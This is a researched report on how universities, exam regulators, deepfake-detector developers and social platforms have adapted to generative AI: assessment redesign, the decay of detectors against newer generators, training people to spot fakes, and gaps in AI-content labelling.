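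By 2026, many of the people who have to act on AI detectors' results had given up on the tools. Curtin University in Australia switched off the AI detector in Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, on 1 January 2026, and doesn't let staff use other companies' detectors. According to the University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection*, Oxford endorses no detector for academic decisions. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* is mainly concerned with fairness to international students, who may face a misconduct panel for the way they write in a second language. It proposes that universities stop using detection as their main evidence until the tools have been independently validated.

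Human markers don't do much better. A study by Liz Hardie and colleagues, summarised by Jisc (2025), a digital services provider for British universities and colleges, found that training markers to spot AI-written answers led them to accuse more innocent students.

If 94% of students use AI for assessed work and 12% paste in its text, even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss most of that use. A student can have a chatbot choose the argument, find the sources and criticise three drafts, then write every word themselves. Detectors for images and video have their own problems, but the people using them usually want to know whether something is fake. A teacher wants to know whether the student learned anything, and who wrote the sentences is only a rough guide to that.

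### Telling students the rules

Many universities have set rules for how students may use AI. Under a "traffic light" scheme, a red assignment allows no AI, an amber one allows some uses, such as planning, and a green one allows it freely. Others use a scale with four or five levels, or have students sign a declaration of how they used AI.

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call all of these discursive changes, meaning that they consist only of instructions and work only if students understand them and choose to comply. A structural change alters the task itself, so it works whatever students think of the rules. Telling students to write an essay without AI is a discursive change, while having them write it in a supervised room, or explain it afterwards to a tutor who asks questions, is a structural one.

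They argue that discursive schemes produce an "enforcement illusion". Real traffic lights are backed by cameras and police, but the university version has neither. Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, identifies three assumptions behind the schemes that they criticise: that students can apply abstract categories to their own work, that students will comply even when cheating would benefit them, and that somebody can check.

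The evidence from students and staff mostly supports them. *Making AI work for students* (2026), by the Office for Students (England's university regulator) and the charity Advance HE, reports that students are often unclear about what they may do, and that universities usually can't establish whether a student has followed the policy. According to Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), which is based on research with students, policies that don't work do the most harm to the most conscientious students. *The perfect storm*, by the Quality Assurance Agency, which works on standards in British higher education, describes a gap between the measures institutions have adopted and what staff and students experience day to day.

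Although none of these rules relied on AI being weak, they did rely on students' willingness to obey, and stronger models put more strain on it. A student who cheated with the first ChatGPT often got a bland essay with invented references. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that, by 2026, students were telling the regulator's researchers about classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and got marks comparable to those of people who had worked unaided. Students give up more by being honest as models improve, and some told the researchers that they felt pressed to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn.

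Carrigan, who used to run a large master's programme, thinks the case against rules is overstated. Most students probably want to learn and follow the rules, so telling them what the rules are does some good. Clear expectations also let staff and students talk openly about AI and make misconduct cases easier to target. But he worries that redesigning assessment will take so long, with so little money, that trust in degrees could collapse before it is finished.

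Corbin and colleagues reply that refining rules takes time away from redesigning assessments. Both points seem right, but for different kinds of work. Rules are useful guidance for practice work, where students who ignore them mainly harm their own learning. They are a poor basis for marks that count towards a degree, because an employer can't tell from the degree certificate who followed the rules.

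### Redesigned tasks and the agents that do them

Some teachers changed the task itself. They tied essays to a particular lecture or local case, asked for personal reflection, or spread the marks over many small pieces of online work so they could see how students worked as well as what they produced. These changes were structural, but many relied on AI's weaknesses, usually its lack of context or its difficulty sustaining work over many steps.

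Tests of such tasks were discouraging even with older models. The Hardie study covered 17 types of assessment. FE Week reported that 43 markers graded almost a thousand scripts without being told which were AI-generated, and flagged the ones they suspected. Writing for a specified audience and reflecting on one's own work practice were among the most robust types, but AI answers could still pass. Jisc also described a study in which AI submissions scored, on average, just over half a degree class higher than real students' work, or about five marks out of 100, since British degree classes are usually ten marks wide.

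In *Universities and AI*, telescoper (2026), a lecturer at Maynooth University in Ireland, writes that his mathematics modules used to give 20% of the marks for weekly homework, mainly to make students practise. By September 2025, generative AI could generally solve the problems he set, which it couldn't do a couple of years earlier. Nobody had designed the homework to resist AI, but it was secure while the models were bad at differential equations.

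Then AI tools began to hand in the work themselves. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* mentions browser plug-ins that answer quizzes inside a course website without leaving a trace. In February 2026 an AI agent called Einstein went further: it could log in to a student's course site and do the coursework there. Agents like this do the most damage to assessments that teachers had broken into many small steps. Faking a discussion post, a quiz and a reading log every week with a chatbot was tedious, which helped protect these assessments, but an agent removes that tedium.

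Carrigan had already noted that watching a student's work develop is a good safeguard in a small class where the teacher knows everyone, but that a course with hundreds of students can only do it through a digital platform, where AI agents can work. Structural changes to assessment are therefore not automatically safe. Like a CAPTCHA, a task that is secure only because current models can't do it stops being secure once models can.

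### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney dealt with this by giving up on security for most coursework. Its two-lane approach, which Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman set out in 2023, sorts every assessment into one of two kinds:

- **Secure assessments (lane 1)** establish what a student has learned. They take place in person and under supervision, as written exams, oral exams, laboratory tests or observed work on a placement. The examiner decides whether to allow AI.
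- **Open assessments (lane 2)** help students learn. Teachers may not ban or restrict AI in them, and instead advise students which uses will help and which will get in the way.

The University of Sydney rejects "traffic light" rules on AI use in open assessments as "untenable", arguing that a restriction nobody can enforce damages the assessment. Students instead choose freely from a menu of AI uses, and teachers explain which choices are good for them. A student who lets AI do all the open work is expected to fail the secure assessments, which gives students a reason to do the open work themselves.

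The volume of assessment explains why the University of Sydney didn't supervise everything. In 2024 it ran about 1,900 exams with over 220,000 individual sittings, and around 460 tests during term with over 67,000. Together those equal about 13% of the year's 2.2 million submissions. University staff describe proper supervision as costly, inconvenient and intrusive, so they plan secure assessments across a whole degree and place them at milestones, without requiring one in every course unit. They can reduce supervision further by letting a student prepare a presentation with any AI tools and securing only the live questions that follow.

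Liu also co-wrote *Talk is cheap* with two others, so that paper isn't an independent endorsement of Sydney's model. *Talk is cheap* does warn that applying the model by labelling a task "open" without redesigning it leaves in place the old illusion that the marks certify something.

The change was slow, even at a well-organised university that saw the problem early. A timeline in slides by the University of Sydney starts with a 2023 post that asked what to do if teachers can neither out-design nor outrun AI, continues with new policies and assessment categories, and ends with the redesign of assessments in 2026. Students' chatbots improved many times in those roughly three years, but the plan didn't have to change with each model because it didn't depend on what the models could do.

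Other universities have since borrowed the two-lane model. Curtin University uses the same lanes, and the University of Bath in England has a two-lane model too. The University of New England in New South Wales split all its tasks into "assurance" and "learning" tasks from the first trimester of 2026. Under UNSW's *Assessment and Progression Policy Information Sheet*, at least one secure assessment must cover each of a degree programme's intended outcomes, and a student who fails the only secure assessment for an outcome fails the course. The later universities could start from a scheme that another university had already argued through, which is a kind of carry-over between institutions.

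### What the Office for Students found

In November 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, published its study with Advance HE. Between June and September the researchers held round tables, workshops and interviews with more than 300 people. The participants came from at least 127 institutions and included 91 students or student representatives (McVitty, *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, 2026). The researchers also used an online survey (Office for Students, *Artificial intelligence in higher education*, 2026).

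They concluded that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge or skills being assessed. They also found that AI detectors don't identify AI use consistently or reliably. Practice varied widely, and most of the innovation came from individual teachers and departments. In *Making AI work for students*, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), who work for the two organisations, wrote that many courses had made their high-stakes assessments robust but left others open to AI.

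This study recorded what people said and didn't measure how many assignments AI can pass. It is good evidence that the problem is widespread and well known to those involved, but the grading studies are better evidence of what AI can do. Press coverage made the findings sound starker than they were. Rust (2026) pointed out in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that the phrase "close to impossible", which newspapers used to describe assessing coursework fairly, came from one respondent.

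The Office for Students applied an existing rule to AI instead of writing a new one. Condition B4 of its *Regulatory framework* requires each assessment to be "valid and reliable". The regulator last updated the condition on 24 November 2022, six days before ChatGPT appeared. The new guidance explains what the condition means now. Universities must design assessments that validate students' knowledge and skills, on the assumption that secure assessment will usually do this best. They must also teach students to use AI well and monitor staff who use it to give feedback. Josh Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy, asked for "far greater use of AI-free assessment". If a university doesn't comply, the regulator can attach conditions to its registration, fine it or suspend some of its funding.

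Condition B4 stayed the same as AI improved because it specifies a result and lets universities choose the method. The drawback is that a take-home essay that met the condition in 2022 may not meet it in 2026, and for most of that time nobody told universities when this had changed. McVitty found the conclusions correct but fairly obvious, and noted that the people who must act on them have no roadmap and little money.

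### Exam boards and secondary schools

England's secondary schools were in a better position because reforms in the mid-2010s had cut coursework and moved most marks for GCSEs (taken at 16) and A levels (taken at 18) into exams at the end of the course. The government made these changes for reasons unrelated to chatbots, but few deliberate adaptations to AI have protected as many grades.

Some coursework remains, and many vocational qualifications depend on it. In April 2026 the exam regulator, Ofqual, published advice for the boards that set and award qualifications, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), which explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones. Ofqual considers direct supervision and traditional paper exams likely to reduce the risk of AI malpractice. Boards may use detection tools as evidence, but never as the only evidence. Where no proportionate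 safeguard exists, a board may have to remove or replace the assessment.

The advice that tasks tied to a particular context or data set may be harder for AI was sounder when a pupil had to describe the context to a chatbot than it is now that an agent can open the file itself. Boards are also advised to keep checking whether their safeguards still work as AI changes, and that advice is likely to remain useful.

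Ofqual also warns that a safeguard can undermine the assessment it is meant to protect. If a board cuts off the internet during a research task, pupils can't show that they know how to do research. A moderator who spends the day looking for AI use has less attention left for checking whether the marking is right.

Where coursework remains, exam boards still rely on the threat of penalties. In November, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026), the regulator's head, Ian Bauckham, warned that pupils who use AI in coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A level. A severe penalty can deter pupils even when they are unlikely to be caught, but schools have to be able to prove the offence, and AI detectors can't do that.

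### Do exams test students badly?

The House of Lords Library notes reports of universities returning to handwritten and oral exams. But Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a push back to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). She argues that such exams test students' skills poorly. Few jobs consist of answering unseen questions by hand in two hours. A closed-book exam can't show whether somebody can revise a long argument or run a six-month project, and it favours people who write fast and stay calm.

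Rust, who shares many of these concerns, answers that secure assessment doesn't have to mean the traditional exam. He found the word "traditional" only once in the regulator's report, in a passing reference to the University of Melbourne's list of secure formats. The regulator also supports assignments that reflect real work and use AI responsibly, as long as they still measure what the student knows. He fears that academics will take the push for secure assessment as permission to scrap coursework, and the marking that comes with it, and undo decades of improvement in university assessment.

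Sydney's list of formats supports his point. Its secure lane includes scenario-based conversations, such as a mock meeting between an architect and a client, in which the examiner may let the student use AI. Most of the learning, and potentially most of the marks, can stay in the open lane.

Assessing students through conversation is expensive. Talking to each of 600 first-year students for 20 minutes takes 200 hours of staff time, not counting the time spent on illness or appeals, whereas one invigilator can watch a large room of people writing. A university that needs more secure assessment quickly and cheaply will mostly choose written exams. Coate's objection then applies in practice, even though Rust is right about what the university could do, and written exams could become a competency trap.

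Some teachers think hesitating does more harm. telescoper moved the homework marks in his modules to supervised class tests, where students may bring paper notes but no phones or laptops. He says it worked well in its first year, and many colleagues have done the same. He wants a rule that no unsupervised work counts towards a degree. Otherwise, he argues, a department that tightens its assessment alone will lose students to courses that are easy to pass with a chatbot.

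### Smart glasses and the exam hall

A supervised exam doesn't depend on AI being weak. Telescoper's tests would work equally well whether a model solved his problems badly or perfectly, because his students can't consult it. If that is right, the main concern is devices that let students secretly use any competent model during an exam, rather than more capable models.

Such devices have arrived, and in September 2026 Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* reported a case in New Zealand. Glasses with a camera can read the question paper and show or whisper an answer. An assessment expert thought there were many more cases like it, that exams could not survive wearable AI in their present form, and that banning the devices wouldn't solve the problem. University of Sydney staff had anticipated this, noting in their advice on secure assessment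 that companies are adding AI to glasses, pins and hearing aids. Their framework therefore requires supervisors who can restrict glasses, rings and ear pieces.

This interpretation holds up fairly well, but better models did help create the threat. Candidates have long smuggled hidden earpieces into exams. They used to need an accomplice who could answer the questions, and who might be expensive or might reveal the cheating. AI has replaced the accomplice. Once AI could pass the exam, though, further intelligence added little, because a student who wants a respectable mark doesn't need exceptional answers.

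Smaller models could make cheating in exam halls harder to prevent. Today, where the law allows it, a hall can limit what smart glasses can do by blocking their signal, but that won't work if a model good enough to pass the exam runs on the device itself. This may not be far off, because models of a given ability need less hardware every year. AI progress still affects exam halls, but more by making models smaller and cheaper than by making them more capable.

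Smart glasses are harder for invigilators to police than phones, which students can leave in a bag. A short-sighted student needs her glasses to read the paper and a deaf student needs his hearing aids, so a simple ban would exclude people whom universities have a duty to include. Inspecting each pair would work as long as smart glasses look different from ordinary ones. Oral exams hold up somewhat better, because an examiner who asks for the reasoning behind an answer and then changes the question will notice a student who keeps pausing to read. However, they are also the most expensive format to offer every student.

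Sydney is responding to rising costs by holding fewer secure assessments and protecting them well. But as Ofqual noted in its advice to exam boards, the more weight a single assessment carries, the stronger the incentive to cheat in it. A student whose degree depends on four supervised hours has more reason to buy smart glasses than one who sits a small test every fortnight.

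## Teaching machines and people to spot fakes

A bank checking a customer's face over a video call or a newsroom checking a photograph of a collapsed building mainly wants to know whether the image is fake, unlike a teacher reading an essay. Detection software can answer that question, at least for a while. Researchers can test a detector on fakes newer than the ones it learned from, so this is one of the few fields where they have directly measured how well defenses against older AI work against newer AI.

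### How a detector learns

A detector is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers feed it thousands of pictures labelled real or fake. The network scores each picture, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers so that fakes score higher and real pictures score lower. Nobody specifies what to look for, so the network uses whatever separates the two groups, such as odd skin texture or a blurred edge around a swapped face. Sometimes it uses something irrelevant, such as heavier file compression in one group.

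An operator then picks a threshold and treats every picture that scores above it as fake. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches at that threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives 50%, and scoring every fake above every real picture gives 100%.

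A detector can have a perfect AUROC and still miss most fakes. Suppose it gives three fakes scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and three real pictures scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Every fake scores higher than every real picture, so AUROC is 100%. But if the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches only one of the three fakes.

### What six months did to a detector

In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) at the Alan Turing Institute measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake videos of people talking to webcams. The older version dates from 2024 and its makers generated the newer one in April 2025, a gap the researchers treat as about six months of progress. Each version has more than ten thousand videos of roughly 200 people, and no one appears in both the training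 and test videos.

In their detector, one network examines up to 50 frames of a face, and another checks the results for inconsistencies over time. They trained one copy on the older videos and another on the newer ones, then tested each on both sets.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fakes caught (recall) | Real videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 99.7% | 98.7% | 2.7% |
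| Newer | Newer | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Older | Newer | 90.2% | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Newer | Older | 94.5% | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The detector trained on older videos caught nearly all the fakes from the same period but missed more than a third of those made a few months later. The detector trained on newer videos caught 97.8% of the older fakes, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the older real videos as fake.

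That last figure is a reason for some caution about the others. Real people at webcams did not change between the two versions, so the two sets must differ in something besides the quality of the fakes, perhaps the people or the recording conditions. That difference may also explain some of the drop from 98.7% to 64.2%. About half of the fakes in the newer test set are avatars, which animate a single still photograph and do not appear in the older set. The experiment therefore combines better versions of familiar fakes with a new kind of fake, and a real defender would also face both changes together.

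The detector relied almost entirely on flaws in single frames, which the developers of video generators are trying to remove. Adding the network that looks for inconsistencies over time raised accuracy by only a few percentage points. Richings and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes fakes will keep having flaws a machine can learn to spot. If that stops being true, they see watermarks and records of a file's origin as the only alternatives.

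### Missed fakes make no noise

A detector's recall can fall without the detector losing its ability to tell real from fake. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors to separate human paintings from pictures by two older generators. They tested the detectors on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator with a different internal design. To keep the subjects alike, they had software describe 10,000 human paintings and gave those descriptions to the generator.

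The best detector's recall fell from 99.7% to 56.8%, while its AUROC fell only from almost 100% to 96.6%. It still scored most of the new fakes higher than most of the paintings, but its threshold was now too high. It missed about 4,300 of the 10,000 new pictures, and the other four detectors did worse, missing up to about 5,800.

The best detector wrongly flagged only 0.2% of human paintings, so its operator could have lowered the threshold until it flagged, say, 2%. Setting that threshold requires only human paintings, not examples of the new fakes. The lower threshold would have caught some of the missed pictures, though Thakur and colleagues didn't report how many. They deliberately kept the threshold fixed, as an operator who hadn't noticed the change would.

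An out-of-date detector can look as though it is working well, since it flags few pictures and almost all of its flags are correct, so its operator might well not notice the problem. An artist whose real painting gets flagged will complain, but nobody complains about a fake that passes. The person making the fakes doesn't need any skill at evading detectors, because switching to a newer public generator is enough.

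### Does an old detector give the new one a head start?

A detector that fails against new fakes could still shorten the next adaptation if it needs fewer examples to catch up. Richings and colleagues tested this with the part of their detector that examines single frames. They retrained it on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the newer videos, starting either from the detector already trained on the older fakes or from a network trained only to recognise ordinary objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

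With few new examples to train on, the old detector was the better starting point, but once the training set included about 100 people, the ImageNet network did better. The difference was clearest on avatars, where the ImageNet network reached an F1 score of 81.2% after training on half of the newer videos, against 61.7% for the old detector. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.) Richings and colleagues suspect that the old detector had specialised in flaws found only in the older fakes, and that a network with more general knowledge learned the new flaws more easily.

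This is close to a competency trap, but it is easy to fix. An operator can use the old detector in the first days after a new generator appears, when only a few dozen fakes are available, and discard it once there are enough examples to do without it.

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, found the opposite for still images. They used AI-GenBench, which puts 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 into groups of four by release date. At each step, a detector trains on every generator released so far and is then tested on the next four. Detectors that kept what they had learned at earlier steps scored 2 to 5 AUROC points higher on the next four than detectors that restarted from general-purpose networks.

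The two results may be compatible. In Pellegrini and colleagues' test, each step included only a fixed amount of training, so a detector that kept its earlier learning had more training in total. When they trained the detectors for four times as long at each step, the average score rose by 3.6 points, about as much as it did from keeping the earlier learning. Richings and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving, so a detector that kept its earlier learning had no such advantage. Earlier learning seems to save time or data when either is short, but it is less clear that it makes the finished detector better.

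Keeping old examples is easier to justify than keeping old detectors. When Pellegrini and colleagues updated a detector using only the newest four generators, it got worse at detecting fakes from earlier ones. In the worst case, AUROC on past generators was 82%, compared with 92% for a detector retrained on everything. Mixing in all the fakes from the previous group of generators, half of those from the group before that, a third from the one before that, and so on prevented most of this decline. This approach used 43% as much computing as full retraining, on average, and its AUROC on upcoming generators was less than one point lower.

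### Catching fakes from generators that don't exist yet

The best outcome for a defender would be a detector that catches the next generator's fakes without any update. Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, looked for this in more than 600 simulations. They lined up six collections of fakes by release date, from 2018 to 2024, and updated small detectors month by month on samples of what was then available. Their measure of carry-over, forward transfer, is

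forward transfer at time t = average AUROC of the detector at time t on every collection released after t

A detector that learned something general about fakes would score well above 50%. Averaged over each simulation, every method came out between about 47% and 57%, which is close to guessing. The best result that any detector managed on the very next collection was 59.4%. Whatever advantage a detector had over guessing also shrank to about 54% of its size with each further collection. Fontana and colleagues combined the two figures to estimate how a best-case detector would do after three such steps:

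0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54³ ≈ 0.515

They concluded that each generator leaves its own signature, which doesn't transfer, and that nobody can build a lasting detector by training it once.

Their other results are more encouraging. The detectors could keep up when updated, and updating took about 155 times less computing than retraining from scratch. The best detector ended with an AUROC of 93% across all six collections, against 96% for full retraining. An organisation with one good graphics card could maintain such a detector if somebody supplied the new fakes.

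Some detection ability does transfer to later generators, however. On AI-GenBench, Pellegrini and colleagues' standard detectors scored between 85% and 95% on the next four generators, and their best combination of methods reached 97.4%. One of those detectors was built on a small network and scored 89%, so network size can't be the main reason for the gap.

A better explanation is how much the kind of fake changed in each test. In Fontana and colleagues' sequence, the 2018 collection contains low-resolution face swaps, while the last two contain wholly synthetic pictures of everyday scenes and objects. There is no reason to expect a detector that has learned to find the seam around a swapped face to recognise a synthetic photograph of a lorry. AI-GenBench contains only wholly synthetic images, and many of its generators are closely related. Detection seems to carry over fairly well between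 generators of the same kind and hardly at all when the kind of fake changes. The art detectors fall somewhere in between. Because the 96.6% AUROC accompanied a recall of 56.8%, AI-GenBench's scores should not be read as the share of new fakes caught.

### Variety helps

If every generator leaves somewhat different traces, a detector trained on images from many generators should depend less on the traces of any one. Park and Owens tested this idea with *Community Forensics*, a 2025 dataset of 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. According to *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), their work showed that detectors cope better with unfamiliar generators when they are trained on more generators and more diverse ones. Researchers also associate diversity with general resilience.

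Preparing detectors for conditions that don't depend on the generator also helps. Social media platforms compress and resize pictures no matter which program made them. When Pellegrini and colleagues compressed their training images up to three times to mimic repeated sharing, the average AUROC on upcoming generators rose from 90.1% to 93.3%.

Detectors remain far from reliable on Gushchin and colleagues' own dataset, REALIS, which has 1.43 million images, both real ones and synthetic ones from 42 recent generators. In the hardest part of the test, the real and synthetic images closely match in content and have gone through several kinds of processing. The best publicly available specialised detector scored 55.0% on this part, barely above guessing, and the best detector trained on REALIS scored 75.2%. Processing mostly led detectors to flag more real images as fake, which is a different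 error from the one that new generators cause.

Some developers now focus on updating detectors quickly instead of trying to build one that lasts. Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe such a system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. Their company, BitMind, runs a permanent contest in which some participants earn rewards for producing fakes that fool current detectors and others for submitting detectors that catch them. New generators enter the contest within hours, and the company periodically turns the results into a finished detector. When they tested successive versions on fakes from generators that an early version had never encountered, AUROC rose from 84.2% to 90.2% for images and from 86.4% to 93.6% for video.

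Every version of BitMind's detector still goes out of date, but the contest that produces the next one carries over. Keeping a detector current also doesn't make it accurate enough to act alone. On a collection of deepfake videos that circulated online in 2024, one version caught 24% of the fakes when its threshold was set to flag 1% of real videos. At these rates, if 1% of a platform's videos were fake, about four-fifths of the videos it flagged would be real.

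All of these updates need examples of the new fakes, and Richings and colleagues expect that collecting them will be the bottleneck when a generator isn't publicly available. AI companies could speed this up by giving detector developers a few thousand images or videos from a new generator before releasing it. This wouldn't help with generators that criminal groups build or modify in private.

### Training people to look

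People often have to judge a picture without software, so they adapt by learning what fakes look like. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested how well this works with 524 volunteers and five generators of human faces. Each volunteer was tested on one generator. They judged 10 single images and 10 pairs, took a short training course with a video and practice questions, and then judged 20 more. One group learned about the flaws of all five generators, while the other learned only about the generator they were tested on.

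The table gives average accuracy on single images, where guessing would give 50%.

| Generator | General training: before | After | Specific training: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
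| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

Before any training, people spotted faces from the two newest generators more easily than faces from the two oldest. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 tend to look too perfect, which untrained people notice at once, while StyleGAN3's odd skin patterns become clear only under magnification.

This is good evidence that a newer generator doesn't have to be harder for people to detect, but it doesn't show that fakes are getting easier to spot. The real photographs came from a public collection of faces that the StyleGAN developers used to train their models, so the older fakes closely resembled the real pictures next to them. The researchers also used each generator's output as it came, whereas someone trying to deceive would ask for worse lighting and a less flattering face, and would throw away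 the failures.

Specific training generally helped more than general training. Its advantage on single images was statistically clear for GRAM-HD, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, but not for the two StyleGAN generators. In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 group, general training made people worse at judging single images because they began to mistake real photographs for fakes. They had learned a list of suspicious signs, most of them typical of other generators, and real photographs sometimes show those signs too.

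Five months later, 342 of the volunteers retook the test without seeing the training material again. None of the 20 comparisons with their earlier results showed a statistically significant decline, and they did about as well on new images. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the training lasts. The study had no untrained group for comparison, the main follow-up test reused the same images, and with about 34 people for each combination of generator and training, the study could have missed a modest decline.

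### Training intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 32 US government analysts. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session with an expert, and judged 40 more. Half of the analysts saw the two sets of images in the opposite order, so the researchers could compare how trained and untrained analysts judged the same images.

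The untrained analysts were right 72% of the time, about as often as members of the public in earlier research. Training raised this by 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4. Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points. The estimated gain for AI-generated images was 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a group this size.

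Learning to trust real photographs is useful, because earlier courses often made people doubt them. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which training raised people's accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real ones by 5. Their own session included seven real photographs with flaws such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw alone doesn't prove a photograph is fake. That lesson should stay useful when image generators change.

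The rest of the session may not last as well. It taught analysts to look for mistakes that generative AI tends to make, such as deformed hands, garbled lettering and impossible shadows. Both the examples and the test used images from 2024 generators. The trial did not retest the analysts later to see how much they remembered.

Neither experiment trained people on old fakes and then tested them on later ones. Guo and colleagues kept each volunteer with the same generator throughout, and their general course covered all five generators that appeared in the tests. Adaptation requires people to remember what they learned and the knowledge to stay useful once the fakes change, but their results show only that people remember. Guo and colleagues could test whether the knowledge stays useful with mostly existing materials, by giving volunteers the StyleGAN2 course and then testing them on faces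 from GPT-5.

Remembering the training could even do harm. Five months afterward, 74% of Guo and colleagues' volunteers still reported using an overly perfect appearance as a sign of a fake. If the next generator produces ordinary, slightly unflattering faces, people who remember that rule may trust its pictures more than people who were never trained.

Checks that don't rely on the picture itself don't have this weakness. Kamali and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, somebody posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake in England. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge. The inspection would have exposed a perfect fake as easily as a clumsy one, but it delayed 32 train services.

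## Labelling AI-generated media on platforms

Detectors search a file for flaws, and better generators leave fewer of them. Labelling can instead use a record that a company's AI tool attaches to every picture it makes. A social media platform can read that record and tell viewers that the picture came from AI. Because this doesn't depend on how the picture looks, a perfect fake from next year's model should be as easy to label as a clumsy one from 2023.

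### Signed records and invisible watermarks

The main standard for such records is Content Credentials. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began working on it in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees the standard, and people often call the standard C2PA too.

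A Content Credential is metadata, meaning information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The AI company's software writes a statement that the file came from generative AI and computes a short numerical fingerprint of the picture. It signs both with the company's secret key. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the picture or the statement.

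The signature makes a credential hard to forge, but the credential can still be lost. Many programs drop metadata when they save a smaller copy of a file, and a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata.

Google's watermark, SynthID, alters the image itself in a pattern that machines can read but people can't see (heise online, *Finally uniform AI labeling?*). A watermark can therefore survive when the metadata is lost, and may contain an identifier that leads back to the lost record. But EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that heavy compression or editing can defeat SynthID, and that it failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. People have also built tools that claim to remove the watermark.

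Text is harder to mark because a pasted paragraph has no metadata and few places to hide a pattern. SynthID marks text by slightly steering the model's choice of words. OpenAI also developed a text watermark, but according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), OpenAI was still looking for alternatives, partly because it feared the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers.

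### Four places to lose a label

A viewer sees a label only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives editing and uploading, the platform checks for that kind of mark, and the platform displays what it finds. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 66% of AI-made posts would be labelled.

In October 2025 the Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file contained a Content Credential. Its reporters posted the clip on eight platforms with default settings, and all eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube displayed a warning, and viewers had to click through to find it. The warning described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

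OpenAI had labelled the clip, but the platforms removed the label, although several of their owners help run the coalition behind the standard. One clip can't show how often labelling fails. OpenAI's own labelling was also incomplete, because the version of Sora it offered to software developers added neither the credential nor the visible watermark.

### Indicator's audits

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested labelling on a larger scale that same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms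 read the metadata but sometimes use the result only internally.

In March 2026 Indicator made more than 200 new images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, found that the two scores of 67% resulted from which metadata each platform read, not from random misses. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, because Meta recorded the AI origin in an ordinary photo metadata field that LinkedIn didn't check. Pinterest checked that field and recognised Meta's content. It also read OpenAI's Content Credentials, but not Google's, which used a different version of the same standard. Instagram seemed to check the photo field and ignore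 Content Credentials.

This makes it hard to compare the audits over time. Indicator tested the same five platforms both times and reports that all except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October. But the October audit included videos from TikTok's own tool, while the March audit covered only the three generators, and a platform's score depends heavily on which generators the auditor picks. If half of the March items had come from Meta's tools instead of about a third, LinkedIn would have scored around 50% without changing anything. Posting more items wouldn't fix this, because the failures were systematic.

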